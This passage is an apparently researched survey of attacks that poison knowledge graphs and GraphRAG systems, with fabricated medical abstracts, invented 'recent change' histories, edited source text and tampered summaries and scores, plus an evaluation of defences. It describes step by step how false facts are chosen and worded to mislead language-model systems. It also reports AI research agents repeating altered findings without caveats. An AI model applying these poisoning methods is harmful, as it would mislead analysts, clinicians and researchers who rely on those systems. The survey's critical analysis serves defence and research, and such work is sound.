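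False reports can also lead to bad detection rules. Ranade and colleagues explain that security teams write rules and generate alerts from what their graphs record about past attacks. A rule based on "clicks an icon" would fire on ordinary users all day, and staff would soon switch it off or ignore it. A more careful forgery could produce a rule that looks reasonable but never fires.

The harm from a false report depends heavily on whether anyone checks the system's answer before acting on it. An analyst who checks a surprising answer against the original report may lose an hour, whereas a system that automatically blocks addresses or suppresses alerts can act on the mistake immediately. Kabra and colleagues advise that an engineer review every generated plan before anyone deploys it. That review can catch a rule that would fire constantly, but the engineer would also have to check whether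 the report is true to catch a convincing false one.

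## False papers and medical graphs

Ranade and colleagues followed a single fake sentence into a security graph. In medicine, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024) measured the whole path from a false document to a changed ranking for hundreds of cases in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*. In their attack, Scorpius, the attacker promotes a drug by publishing a fake paper, perhaps on a preprint server, where researchers post work before peer review. Software collects the fake paper along with millions of real ones and extracts facts from them all. A scientist who then asks which drugs might treat a disease finds the promoted drug near the top of the list.

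Yang and colleagues built their graph from the abstracts of 3,818,528 papers. It holds 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes. They tested the two halves of the path separately before running the complete attack. They added the fake abstracts only to their own copy of the collection.

### One added fact

The first test added one false fact directly to the graph, without using a paper, to link the promoted drug to the target disease. Three link predictors (DistMult, ConvE and ComplEx) then ranked all drugs for that disease. The share of promoted drugs ranked in the top ten rose from 1.9% to 64.3%, and the share ranked first rose from 0.3% to 48.2%.

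The ranking tested the same fact that had been added, which makes this result less surprising. Training raises the scores of stored facts, and exact matching would have returned the drug every time. Still, the test shows that a predictor can learn a false fact even when it also learns from millions of real papers. ConvE's rankings moved least. It shares most of its parameters across all entities and links, so one new fact has less influence.

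In a second version, the attacker tries to promote a drug for every disease at once. The ranking uses PageRank, which scores an entity highly if other high-scoring entities link to it. The promoted drugs kept rising until the attacker had added about ten links. PageRank scores do not depend on whether a drug treats anything, so this version measures how prominent the drug is in the graph. Yang and colleagues overstate the measure when they describe it as relevance to all diseases.

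### One altered abstract

In the second test, Yang and colleagues checked whether extraction software would accept a false claim. They took 2,000 drug–disease pairs that had no link in the graph and swapped the names of each pair into a real abstract chosen at random. Each of the four extraction tools they tried linked at least 30% of the pairs. They then used a program to replace 60% of the words, which would hide the copying from a plagiarism checker but turned some of the text into nonsense. The tools still linked at least 20% of the pairs.

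A sentence in one of the altered abstracts describes researchers randomly assigning patients to receive either the promoted substance or distilled water. It includes no claim that the substance worked. A tool that uses this sentence to link the drug to the disease records only that a trial took place, but a user of the graph may take the link as evidence for the treatment. The test counted any type of link between the drug and the disease as a success.

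Swapping names into old text is crude, but fraudsters already seem to do much the same. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) describes paper mills, businesses that fabricate manuscripts and sell them to researchers who want more publications. The mills have probably worked from templates of ready-made sentences, changing only the specialist terms.

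### Choosing the fact and writing the paper

The complete attack aims for text that reads like a real abstract and a false fact that doesn't stand out. Scorpius works in five steps:

1. Collect about 20 entities around the drug and 20 around the disease, and list the missing links among them. Discard any link that would fail ROAR's plausibility rule.
2. Score each remaining link for effect and concealment, and choose the one with the best combination.
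3. Find a real sentence from which the extraction tool reads the desired relation, and swap in the new names.
4. Have ChatGPT expand the sentence into an abstract. BioBART, a model for biomedical text, then rewrites it but keeps the words that the extraction tool relies on.
5. Add the abstract to the collection, extract the graph again and rank the drugs.

The *effect* score estimates how much adding a false fact m would help the target fact t, which says that the drug treats the disease:

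effect(m, t) = ∇L(t)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(m)

L is the training loss of a fact, which is low when the model scores the fact as plausible. ∇L is the direction of change in the embeddings that raises this loss fastest. H describes how strongly training on the existing facts keeps the embeddings at their current values. The score is high if training on m would change the embeddings in a way that also makes t more plausible. Like the influence estimates of Bhardwaj and colleagues, the score avoids retraining the model for every candidate.

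The *concealment* score is the plausibility that the model gives to m before the attack. Scorpius converts both scores into probabilities with an exponential function and multiplies them, so it picks the link whose original scores have the highest sum. Suppose a direct link from drug to disease scores 3 for effect and −2 for concealment, and a link from the drug to a related gene scores 1 for each. Scorpius picks the link to the gene, because its scores add up to 2 and those of the direct link add up to 1.

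The false paper therefore does not have to mention the target disease. In the article's example, the drug is pregabalin and the disease is pterygium, a growth on the eye. The chosen fact is that pregabalin inhibits elastin, a protein, and the generated abstract describes an experiment on clogged arteries in mice. Someone who checked every paper about pterygium would not find the false paper.

One false abstract can be enough because the software takes a majority vote when papers support different relations between the same two entities. If no real paper connects a pair, the false abstract provides the only vote.

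### How far one abstract moved a drug

Yang and colleagues ran the complete attack on 400 drug-disease pairs, matching each of the 80 drugs that appear most often in the literature with five random diseases. They report that one abstract raised 71.3% of the pairs "from the top 1,000 to the top ten".

The article gives the 71.3% in its abstract and introduction without naming a defence level, which makes the figure hard to interpret. Before the ranking, a filter removes the extracted links it classifies as malicious. Its three levels, low, medium and high, differ only in the threshold, and a higher level removes more links. The promoted drugs rose substantially at the low and medium levels and much less at the high one, so the figure is very unlikely to describe the high level.

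The wording also suggests that the 71.3% figure covers only drugs that already ranked in the top 1,000, the top 6% of drugs in the graph. This would explain why it exceeds the 64.3% from the first test, even though a fake paper should do no better than a fact added by hand. So 71.3% is probably not the chance that any drug can reach the top ten for any disease.

The test made the attack harder in one way, because common drugs have many true facts that make their rankings difficult to change. Rare and new drugs were easier to promote, and their makers have the most to gain from extra attention. The test also made the attack easier, because Scorpius calculates its scores from the victim's own graph and ranking model, whereas ROAR's attacker has only a partial copy. It is fair to assume this access for a graph that anyone can download, as this one is, but not for a drug company's private graph.

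Scorpius also ranks single drug–disease links rather than answering questions with several hops or conditions. Suppose a scientist asks for a drug that treats a disease and acts on a particular gene. In a system like CQD, a low score for the gene would keep the drug's total low even if a false paper raised its score for the disease. The attacker might need a second false paper for the gene, but Yang and colleagues didn't test this. ROAR's tests on medical questions covered several conditions, but they put the false facts directly into the graph. Neither study tests whether a false document can lead to a wrong answer to a complex query. Later work such as *KEPo* (2026) also poisons medical text, but it targets GraphRAG.

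### What protected the graph and what didn't

The strict filter gave the best protection, and the result is fairly strong evidence because the attacker knew the filter. Scorpius skips any link that the filter would reject, so at the high level it could only use links with less effect. However, the filter also removes many true links, which makes the graph less useful for its ordinary purposes. Yang and colleagues list this as a limitation and hope that a filter trained on labelled examples would do better.

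Reading the papers helped much less. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the abstracts, and 78.2% of the false ones passed even a strict setting. GPT-4 is old now, and a newer model would probably catch more careless errors. But nobody can tell from an abstract about a plausible experiment whether the experiment was done. Human evaluators couldn't easily tell the false abstracts from real ones either. The article also argues that the text has better perplexity than ChatGPT's, meaning that a language model can predict it more easily. This is weak evidence, since Scorpius produces two versions of each abstract and keeps the one with the better perplexity.

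Larger graphs were less vulnerable to the attack, as were graphs with more types of entity. Yang and colleagues shrank their graph to 20,000 entities by removing the least connected ones, and expanded it to 120,000 entities of ten types by adding facts from PrimeKG, another medical graph. Even the largest version remained vulnerable at the low filter level.

Yang and colleagues also compared a graph built from peer-reviewed papers with one built from a year of preprints on the server bioRxiv. When the attacker promoted a drug for one disease, the preprint graph was more vulnerable at all three filter levels. The researchers attribute this to the higher quality of reviewed papers, but the test can't establish that. The false abstract was added to both collections automatically, so the test didn't measure whether peer review keeps false papers out. The two graphs also had equal numbers of entities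 but not necessarily equal numbers of facts. The reviewed graph drew on a far larger literature, so its entities may have had more true facts around them.

### False papers that got through

Reviewers evidently let many fake papers through. Scancar and colleagues trained a classifier on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 cancer papers that journals had retracted as suspected paper-mill products, then screened 2.6 million others. It flagged 261,245 of them (9.87%). A flag means only that the text resembles the retracted papers. If the classifier wrongly flagged 4% of genuine papers, about 100,000 of the flags would be false. The flagged share also grew over time in the top tenth of journals by impact factor, so accepting only papers from prestigious journals wouldn't solve the problem.

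Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) reports on an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers connected with a suspected paper mill, the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network. Patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cite these papers. Paper mills aim to sell authorship, not to promote a particular drug, but extraction software would still read their claims.

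Leaving out preprints has a similar weakness, because a graph can still pick up a preprint's false claims from a later paper that cites it. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher in Sweden, and her team posted two preprints and two blog posts in early 2024 about "bixonimania", an eye condition they had made up. By April, chatbots from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI were treating it as real. Some scientists also cited the preprints, even though at least one of the preprints stated outright that it was invented.

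An attacker may not have to write the paper. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) planted altered datasets where AI research agents would find them and gave the agents ordinary research questions. In 49.56% of 450 runs, the agent's final report presented the false finding without any caveat. None of the five topics was medical, but a medical version could produce false papers with honest authors, and a check on the authors' reputations would find nothing wrong. When the agents had to audit where each dataset came from and whether it agreed with related data, the share of reports presenting the false finding without a caveat fell to zero, although the agents still used the altered data in 40% of runs.

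### Medicine and security compared

Security graphs have to take in new reports quickly, whereas drug researchers can usually wait for confirmation. Xi and colleagues therefore call biomedicine a more "conservative" field, whose graphs rely more on trustworthy, curated sources. They add that these graphs have grown so large that their builders increasingly use third-party data, which can contain misinformation.

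Their own medical graph, for example, comes partly from DrugBank, a drug database, and partly from GNBR, a set of relations that software extracted from abstracts. Scorpius attacks the same extraction method. So a "curated" medical graph can contain facts that no expert has checked, while much of a threat graph comes from official records with fixed fields. The two kinds of graph differ less in how well they are vetted than their reputations suggest, and the difference can disappear in an emergency. Yang and colleagues note that new topics such as COVID-19 are likelier targets because they attract more attention, and several graph builders drew on preprints during the pandemic.

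The medical graph of Xi and colleagues is also much denser than their threat graph, with about 66 facts per entity compared with fewer than six. Scorpius's attacks worked best on rare drugs and small graphs, which suggests that a single false fact would do more damage in the threat graph, especially for new malware. However, ROAR's false facts promoted the chosen treatment more successfully than the chosen remedy for a software flaw, so this inference may not hold.

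A wrong answer usually takes longer to hurt anyone in medicine than in security, where a team may act on a recommended remedy the same day. A drug that moves up the rankings in a research graph still has to pass laboratory tests and clinical trials before doctors prescribe it, so the more likely result is wasted research. This protection is weaker where doctors get advice directly from the graph, as in the system that Xi and colleagues attacked, or where other software uses the graph as a reference. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, used a medical graph to check what language models wrote, and the check caught 91.9% of the harmful content. If an attacker had first added a false claim to that graph, the check could have approved the same claim in a model's output.

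## Systems in which a language model builds or reads the graph

A false claim in a document affects a GraphRAG system's answer only if the system extracts the claim into the graph, retrieves it for the query and uses it in the answer. Planted passages often fail at one of these steps, so researchers have designed attacks that target particular steps. Some of these attacks require far more access than others.

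### Why planted passages work less well

Liang and colleagues give the example of an analyst who asks how to mitigate the malware Stuxnet. In the true chain of facts, Stuxnet uses DLL injection, which runs malicious code inside another program, and a setting on each computer can block that technique. PoisonedRAG plants short passages that repeat the question and name a wrong remedy, such as user training, without using this chain. Ordinary text retrieval finds these passages easily because they resemble the question.

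GraphRAG weakens the attack at two points. During extraction, the model writes its own descriptions of entities and relations, and it may leave out the false claim. If true and false statements appear in the same passage, it tends to keep the true one. During retrieval, the system favours facts whose entities have many links. For example, DLL injection has many links, while user training may have only the one that the attacker planted. *KEPo* adds that planted claims often form small groups cut off from the rest of the graph, which rank low.

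Liang and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG against GraphRAG and ordinary retrieval on four sets of about 300 questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the attacked system's model. The attack's success rate was 11 to 31 percentage points lower on GraphRAG, but it never fell below 57%. That figure probably overstates the attack's effect, because in the main tests they counted any wrong answer as a success, including mistakes the system would have made anyway.

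### One false fact behind many questions

GRAGPoison, the attack that Liang and colleagues designed for GraphRAG, targets the facts that lead to the answer instead of the answer itself. It has four steps:

1. Have a language model break each target question into steps and guess which facts it depends on.
2. Pick the fact that the most questions share, cross those questions off, and repeat until none are left.
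3. For each chosen fact, write text that supports a competing one. In the example, Stuxnet now uses process hollowing, which replaces the code of a legitimate program. The text presents this as a recent change, denies the old fact and gives a reason.
4. Write more text that connects the false technique to five supporting entities, and connects those to Stuxnet.

The fourth step adds the links that the false technique would otherwise lack. Using three supporting entities instead of none raised the success rate by 40% to 60%. On cybersecurity questions, removing the date from the claim of a recent change lowered the success rate by 33 points, and removing the reason lowered it by 24. The researchers chose dates after the model's training had ended, so nothing it had learned could contradict them. Threat intelligence is especially vulnerable to this trick because malware authors do change their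 techniques and analysts expect to read about such changes.

With GPT-4o writing the text, GRAGPoison succeeded on 96.4% of the cybersecurity questions, compared with 68.4% for PoisonedRAG. On the other three question sets it succeeded on between 76% and 89%. When the attacker wanted one particular wrong answer, it succeeded on 95.0% of the cybersecurity questions. On the geography questions, GRAGPoison used 105 tokens per question and PoisonedRAG used 154. That is 68% as much text, or about a third less, although the paper's introduction claims 68% less.

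This attacker needs very little access. They publish text that the victim will collect, and they guess what analysts will ask. Both steps are realistic against a team that collects public reports, although the experiment inserted the text directly into the collection, bypassing any filter or editor.

### False histories

*KEPo* extends the idea of a recent change into a whole history. The attacker asks the victim's system the target question and notes the true answer. A language model then invents an earlier state, a series of events leading from it to the true fact, and further events leading to the false one, which has the latest date. The text also cites made-up authoritative sources. In the BusyBox example, the history would include the fact that a credential reset once fixed Mirai and end with a new advisory that recommends something else. Because the text contains the true fact, extraction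 attaches the false one to a well-connected part of the graph.

The paper supports this design with a calculation of conditional perplexity, which measures how surprising a text Y is to a language model that has already read X:

C-PPL(Y | X) = p(Y | X)^(−1/|Y|)

Here |Y| is the number of tokens in Y. Suppose a bare false claim has 20 tokens and a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ given the true facts. Its perplexity is 10^(40/20) = 100. If a 20-token history with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ comes before the claim and makes it almost certain, the perplexity of the whole 40-token text is 10^(30/40), or about 5.6.

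Most of that fall comes from the text's greater length, not the quality of the story. The formula averages over twice as many tokens, so perplexity would drop to 10^(40/40) = 10 even if the longer text were exactly as improbable as the bare claim. GraphRAG also doesn't rank facts by perplexity. The design has better support from an experiment in which removing both invented series of events reduced success on questions about stories from 63% to 37% in LightRAG's local search.

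The table gives average attack success rates, in percent, over questions about stories, medicine and general knowledge. An attack counts as successful only if the answer supports the attacker's choice.

| Attack | GraphRAG, local | GraphRAG, global | LightRAG, local | LightRAG, global | HippoRAG 2 | Ordinary text retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 40.1 | 10.7 | 33.1 | 27.2 | 45.6 | 79.8 |
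| GRAGPoison | 53.8 | 10.7 | 49.1 | 36.9 | 46.9 | 79.5 |
| *KEPo* | 72.2 | 31.7 | 65.3 | 50.3 | 61.7 | 79.8 |

GRAGPoison did much worse in this paper than in its own. With GraphRAG's local search, it reached 80% on MuSiQue, the general-knowledge set that both papers used, but only 29% on the medical questions. Global search was harder to poison in every case, since a short planted text rarely changes the summary of a large group. Linking several false histories raised GraphRAG's local search result by only about one point.

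This attack assumes that the attacker can question the system, which an outsider usually can't do with a security team's internal hunting tool. That hardly matters for well-known malware, because the attacker can look up the true remedy. The attack needed only about 100 words of text to have nearly its full effect.

*KEPo* also tested Gemini, Claude 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 as the model that writes LightRAG's answers. The attack's success rate differed by only a few percentage points between them. On the medical questions, it succeeded in 58% of local searches with Claude 4 and 59% with Llama 3.1, a much weaker model. Within this range, a better model gave almost no protection. All four are well behind the best current models, and nobody has shown whether the best ones would flag a history as suspect when all its details are consistent.

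### A test on building rules

The comparisons so far come from researchers promoting their own attacks. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) used hypotheses and scoring that were set out before any attack was run. The test used a single LightRAG index of official guidance on UK building rules and 150 questions with checkable answers, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. An attack counted as successful only if the answer left out the right value, contained the attacker's value and wasn't a refusal.

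The PoisonedRAG method succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions with five planted passages per question. A version of GRAGPoison succeeded on 22, contrary to He's prediction that it would do better. Both rates are far below those in the earlier papers. Strict scoring explains part of the gap. The subject matter may explain more of it, since questions about exact values in separate clauses probably share few facts.

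Invented notices of an amendment resemble the false histories but had a different effect. The system repeated them in all 18 answers but often gave the correct value as well, and the scoring counted those answers as right. A threat hunter could likewise get the correct remedy followed by a false warning that a new version of the malware resists it. Scoring that checks only for the correct value would not detect that harm.

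He also traced how text reaches the answering model. LightRAG writes a description of each entity and relation, and these descriptions don't record which document they came from. When a filter withheld the passages of a genuine but unregistered amendment, the amendment's wording still reached the model through the descriptions in 14 of 16 cases. The planted text also reached the model this way. Blocking a suspicious report when someone asks a question may therefore be too late, because the graph's descriptions already include its content.

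### Changing a few words

*A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* considers an attacker who can't add documents but can edit ones the system already trusts, such as a Wikipedia page. Its first attack aims at a chosen answer. The attacker looks for a group of entities in which the subject of the question is prominent and the summary is short, using the score

V = (1 + D)(1 + C) / log(1 + T)

D measures how many links the subject has within the group, C measures how often it lies on the shortest path between other entities, and T is the length of the summary. The attacker then ranks the passages about the subject and its neighbours, giving half the weight to their importance in the graph and the rest to relevance and tone. GPT-4o rewrites the top few. The attack succeeded 56% of the time with one rewritten passage and 91% of the time with three.

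The headline figure of 93.1% is for *The Little Prince*, which had the highest result of the three texts. The average was 91.3%, compared with 70.4% for PoisonedRAG. The paper also highlights its smallest edit, 48 words out of 94,496. Edits averaged 155 words in *The Little Prince* and 325 words, or 0.8% of the text, in a Wikipedia article on the 2007–2008 financial crisis.

The second attack tries to break the graph as a whole. If a report contains "Mirai targets BusyBox" followed by "it launches DDoS attacks", the extracting model must link "it" to Mirai. The attacker replaces such words with vaguer ones, so the model may create a second entity for the unnamed program. One entity in the graph then targets BusyBox and another launches DDoS attacks, so a query for an entity that does both finds no match. Edits to fewer than 0.05% of the words cut accuracy from 95% to 50% on GraphRAG and from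 90% to 45% on LightRAG. Swapping words for synonyms, regardless of what they referred to, left accuracy at 85% on both.

Each collection in these tests was a single long document with only 20 to 30 questions, so a loss of 45 points means about 9 to 14 more wrong answers. The paper also reports that only 28% of the original links survived in the graph of an article on the Russo-Ukrainian War. Language models don't extract exactly the same graph twice, and the paper doesn't report how many links survive when the graph is rebuilt from unedited text, so the edits may have caused only part of the loss. The test with synonyms partly checks for this, since those edits also required a new graph but did much less damage.

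A collection of many reports should be harder to break in this way, because other documents would still connect Mirai to both facts. Outsiders also can't normally edit a security firm's report or a government alert, although shared wikis and open code repositories are more exposed. The paper used GPT-4o-mini to build the graphs and didn't test a stronger model, which might resolve vague references better. The chosen-answer attack also relies on the score V, which depends on the graph's groups, links and summaries, but the paper assumes an attacker who can't see the graph. An attacker who has all the same documents might build a copy. *KEPo* left the attack out of its comparison, stating that it requires full access to the database.

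### False paths in a stored graph

In other systems, the language model only reads a finished graph. *RAG Safety* attacks four such systems as they answer questions over Freebase. GPT-4 proposes five plausible wrong answers to each question, all entities in the graph. A second model suggests sequences of relations that would normally lead to an answer, and the attacker adds facts so that these sequences lead to the wrong answers. The attacker can add up to four facts per wrong answer, or 20 per question.

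The table gives results on WebQSP, in percent, before and after the attack. An exact match requires all the correct answers and no others.

| System | Exact match | First answer right | At least one right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 45.8 → 8.9 | 79.6 → 48.5 | 85.9 → 75.6 |
| SubgraphRAG | 51.3 → 27.5 | 76.7 → 66.2 | 80.3 → 76.0 |
| GCR | 44.3 → 34.5 | 78.5 → 69.1 | 89.8 → 85.8 |
| G-retriever | 31.9 → 25.9 | 64.5 → 59.6 | 72.4 → 67.4 |

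The attack mostly added wrong answers without removing the right ones. An analyst with a poisoned threat graph might see the correct remedy, such as a credential reset, listed among several useless ones. That wastes time, but it is less dangerous than one might infer from the fall in exact matches. The danger is greater for RoG, which ranked one of the attacker's answers first on 43% of the questions.

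RoG's large losses may be partly due to the experimental set-up. The attacker plans the false paths with the same specialised model that RoG uses to plan its searches, so they are unusually close to the paths RoG searches for. The paper's own explanation is that RoG also uses that model to write the final answer, whereas GCR passes its candidates to a general-purpose model.

Retrieval gave little protection. The system retrieved at least one false fact for more than 90% of the attacked questions, which left the answering model to reject the false facts. More capable answering models didn't reject many. With RoG's retrieval unchanged, the attack cut exact matches from 41.3% to 8.9% for GPT-4 and from 41.9% to 11.8% for DeepSeek-V3, neither of which is a current model.

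*RAG Safety* calls its setting black-box because the attacker can't see inside the answering system, but the attacker can read the whole graph and add facts to it. Anyone can do that with Wikidata, but with a security team's graph it would take an employee, a stolen account or a partner who contributes data. The test was also easier than an attack on a full graph, because each question came with its own extract of about 4,200 facts. Twenty false facts make up about 0.5% of an extract that size, whereas ROAR's false facts made up only 0.01% of the threat graph.

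### Tampering with summaries, links and scores

A GraphRAG system stores more than facts. It may also keep summaries of groups, links between levels of the graph, and scores that decide what the search looks at first. Park, Le and Cooper (2026), in *Hop-Decayed Influence*, attack these while leaving the extracted facts alone. Their attacker has a sample of likely questions and rates each entity v by how close it is to the entities named in them:

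influence(v) = Σ λ^d

The sum runs over every entity s named in every question, and d is the number of links between s and v. With λ = 0.5, an entity one link away from the subjects of six questions scores 6 × 0.5 = 3, while an entity named directly in two questions scores 2. The attacker therefore starts with the first entity. At each chosen entity, the attacker inserts false associations into a summary, adds links to unrelated entities, or lowers its score and raises the scores of mediocre entities.

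The table shows the best version of the attack in each test, on two sets of questions drawn from Wikipedia. Extra links worked best in the first three tests, and altered scores worked best in the last.

| System and questions | Items changed | Success | GRAGPoison's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG, HotpotQA | 300 of 6,328 | 91.7% | 85.6% |
| GraphRAG, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 450 of 9,328 | 88.2% | 88.7% |
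| HippoRAG 2, HotpotQA | 330 of 440,020 | 88.2% | 86.3% |
| HippoRAG 2, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 49 of 311,419 | 94.4% | 87.2% |

The often-quoted figure of 49 changes is the best case for the attacker. On Microsoft's GraphRAG, the attacker had to change nearly 5% of the items. GRAGPoison, which needs no access to the database, did about as well on one set of questions. An attack counted as successful if it made a right answer wrong, so the attacker didn't control the new answer.

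Some of the paper's other figures are inconsistent. It reports that each change to HippoRAG 2 on HotpotQA affected 5.8 questions, so the 330 changes would have affected 1,914, but the test sampled only 1,000. It also gives the 91.7% as the result of changing 4.7% of GraphRAG's items in one place and 0.1%, which would be about six items, in another. The attack clearly does damage, but its claimed efficiency is uncertain.

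Most importantly, the attacker must be able to write to the database after the system has built its index. Park and colleagues consider an insider or a compromised database interface, and point out that some systems keep summaries in plain files and scores in unprotected caches. In a security team, somebody with that access could do simpler things, such as deleting the fact that links Mirai to its remedy. But if they tampered with scores instead, a colleague who checked the facts would find nothing wrong. Comparing the stored files with a protected copy made at indexing would expose the tampering. All the tests used GPT-4o-mini, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that results for other models are unknown.

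### Three levels of access, and removing bridging facts

Tang and colleagues measured how much damage an attacker can do with each extra level of access. Their attacker rewords the question so that the passages that originally ranked in the top ten no longer do. The graph search starts from the top-ranked passages, so the rewording also changes which facts it finds.

- With *rank feedback*, the attacker tries synonyms and keeps those that push the original passages down the ranking. The formula gives half of the total weight to the passage that ranked first and a quarter to the second.
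- With *retriever access*, the attacker also calculates which word swap would lower those passages fastest.
- With *graph access*, the attacker also deletes 5% of the facts that the system has assembled for the question. Bridging facts go first. These connect the main entities of two documents, as (Mirai, mitigate-by, credential reset) might connect a report on Mirai with a guide to resetting passwords.

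The scores below are F1 scores for Llama 3 8B. F1 here measures the word overlap between an answer and the correct one, from 0 to 100. The first column shows results for one retriever on HotpotQA, and the second shows the average across three question sets and three retrievers.

| Attacker's access | HotpotQA | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 52.3 | 30.8 |
| Rank feedback | 37.6 | 19.8 |
| Retriever access | 26.2 | 14.7 |
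| Graph access | 23.7 | 13.9 |

Rewording caused nearly all of the drop in answer scores, and deleting facts as well lowered them by less than one more point on average. Deletion mattered more for finding evidence. In a test with another retriever, the F1 for retrieving supporting sentences was 38.3 before the attack. Rewording based on rank feedback lowered it only to 37.9 and deleting bridging facts only to 37.0, but doing both lowered it to 31.3. This is probably because the graph's links can recover evidence that the first search misses, unless those links have been deleted. Deleting facts at random had almost no effect.

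It isn't obvious who this attacker would be. Tang and colleagues suggest an outside user of a service that displays its sources, but a user who rewords their own question misleads only themselves. To mislead a threat hunter, the attacker would have to alter questions before they reach the system, or plant a badly worded template that analysts reuse. At the third level, the attacker would have to be an insider or control the software that assembles the graph for each question.

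The rewording may also have changed what some questions meant. The rule allows up to five substitutions if the new question stays close to the original in an embedding space, so a question about the wrong version of a product could pass. Some of the lost accuracy might come from answering a different question. The two main models had 8 billion parameters and the five others had 7 billion or fewer, so the results are weak evidence about the systems a well-funded team would use.

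### Standard text defences

Most of the attack papers tried a few general-purpose defences, with poor results. *RAG Safety* and Tang and colleagues tested none.

| Paper | Defence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Reword the question | Success fell by 0 to 2.9 points |
| Liang and colleagues | Let the model use its own knowledge | Success fell by 0.9 to 5.8 points |
| Liang and colleagues | Compare the reasoning in three answers | Stopped about 10% of attacks on geography and medicine, and none on cybersecurity |
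| Liang and colleagues | Flag text with unusual perplexity | Little better than chance on GPT-4o's text; on Llama's, catching 80% meant flagging 60% of clean text |
| Liang and colleagues | Label each text with a trust score | Success fell from 89.2% to 45.7% |
| *KEPo* | Reword the question, ignore instructions in retrieved text, or filter suspicious commands | Success fell by at most 0.6 points |
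| *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* | Perplexity filter, language-model detector, or comparison of meaning with the original | F1 for detection between 0.04 and 0.13, out of 1 |
| Park and colleagues | Perplexity filter or paraphrasing | Missed over 99% of changes |

Many of these defences had little chance of working. Rewording a question doesn't change the graph, so the new wording leads to the same false fact. Two of the three defences in *KEPo* look for commands hidden in the text, but a false history contains none. A perplexity filter can't judge a ranking score because the score is a number, and Park and colleagues concede that their tests don't suit changes to scores or links. The comparison of meaning in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* requires the original document, and a team that has it could find every edit by comparing the two versions word for word. The near-total failures are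 therefore weak evidence that the attacks are hard to detect by other means.

Trust scores worked much better than the other defenses, but the attack still succeeded on nearly half of the questions. The test also favored this defense, because the researchers knew which texts were poisoned and gave those three out of five and all the others five. A real team would have to score its sources without that knowledge, and a false report that an attacker got onto a respected site would receive the top score.

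A defence can also appear to succeed because the system stops answering. He tested every combination of a filter on document sources, a check of the graph's facts and a check of the final answer against its citations. Six of the seven combinations met the target for blocking attacks. But every combination that included the answer check refused 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions, and accuracy without an attack fell by up to 74 points. The source filter alone caused no measurable loss of accuracy. It withheld passages from any document that wasn't on an approved list, whether or not the text was false.

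## Defences that check facts and their sources

The source filter that He tested checks only where a text came from. A security team can also check whether a fact fits the rest of its graph, or whether it matches an independent authority such as the CVE list. These tests can give different results. Suppose a little-known blog reports that Brickerbot now launches DDoS attacks. Plenty of other malware does the same, so the claim fits the graph. But the blog has no track record, and the official catalogues may not mention it.

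### Removing facts that fit badly

Xi and colleagues expected ROAR's false facts to sit awkwardly among their neighbours in the graph. Their filter therefore scores every fact and deletes the ones with the lowest scores. For a fact that links entity v to entity w by relation r, the score is

fit(v, r, w) = −Δ(P(v, r), w)

As before, P follows the relation from v, and Δ measures how far the result is from w. The table shows how the filter affected HIT@5 on ordinary questions, which don't contain the attacker's trigger.

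| Questions about | Nothing removed | 10% of facts removed | 30% of facts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Diagnoses | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Freebase | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.48 |

The filter weakened the attack but also made answers to ordinary questions less accurate. When Xi and colleagues raised the share of deleted facts from 10% to 30%, the HIT@5 of the attacker's chosen flaw fell by 0.23 in the attack that uses only false facts, while HIT@5 for ordinary questions about flaws fell by 0.21. The combined attack was less sensitive to the filter, because deleting facts does not remove the evidence planted in the question.

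A deeper problem is that ROAR's attacker uses the same score to choose the false facts. The attacker calculates it from the positions the attack is meant to produce, while the defender uses the positions the system has learned. The two sets of positions are closer when the attack is more successful.

On the small map, target-by leads from BusyBox, at (0, 0), to (4, 1). Mirai and Brickerbot are each 1 away from that point and the other botnet is 3 away, so the filter would delete the false fact (BusyBox, target-by, other botnet) first. But after the system has trained on 11 such facts, BusyBox is at about (0, 2.54) and target-by leads to (4, 3.54). The botnets in the false facts are now 0.46 away, while Mirai is 1.54 away and Brickerbot 3.54. The filter would delete both true facts before any false one. The map exaggerates the danger, because BusyBox has only two true facts there. In the real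 test, some of the false facts must have fitted badly, or the filter wouldn't have helped.

The defender could instead score new facts with the positions learned before those facts arrived. That would catch the false fact on the map. But if the botnet really had started to attack BusyBox, a true report would produce the same triple and get the same bad score. This method also works less well for new malware, because the system has few facts about it and can only place it roughly.

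In *Cybersecurity Knowledge Graph Improvement with Graph Neural Networks*, Dasgupta, Piplai and colleagues trained a neural network to score security facts from 0 to 1. They took graphs extracted from malware reports, randomly changed 15% of the entities and relations in each, and trained the network to reproduce the originals. One such change would turn "Pegasus uses Android" into "Pegasus uses Windows". Pegasus is spyware, and "uses" here means that it exploits the system.

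The network reached a precision of 0.986 and a recall of 0.964 in a test where it received two entities and had to give the true relation between them the highest score. These figures therefore don't directly measure how many false facts a filter would remove. Dasgupta and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the random changes may have been obvious, and they leave realistic fakes to later work. ROAR's plausibility rule excludes many of the crudest errors that a random swap can produce.

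The network also favours recent information. After training on five new reports about how Pegasus infects iPhones, it raised the scores of facts from those reports and lowered the scores of older ones. Some older facts fell below the 0.5 cut-off and disappeared from the graph. Favouring recent facts is useful when an old remedy has stopped working, but it would also help attackers who present a false fact as a recent change, as GRAGPoison and *KEPo* do.

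### How many true facts a filter costs

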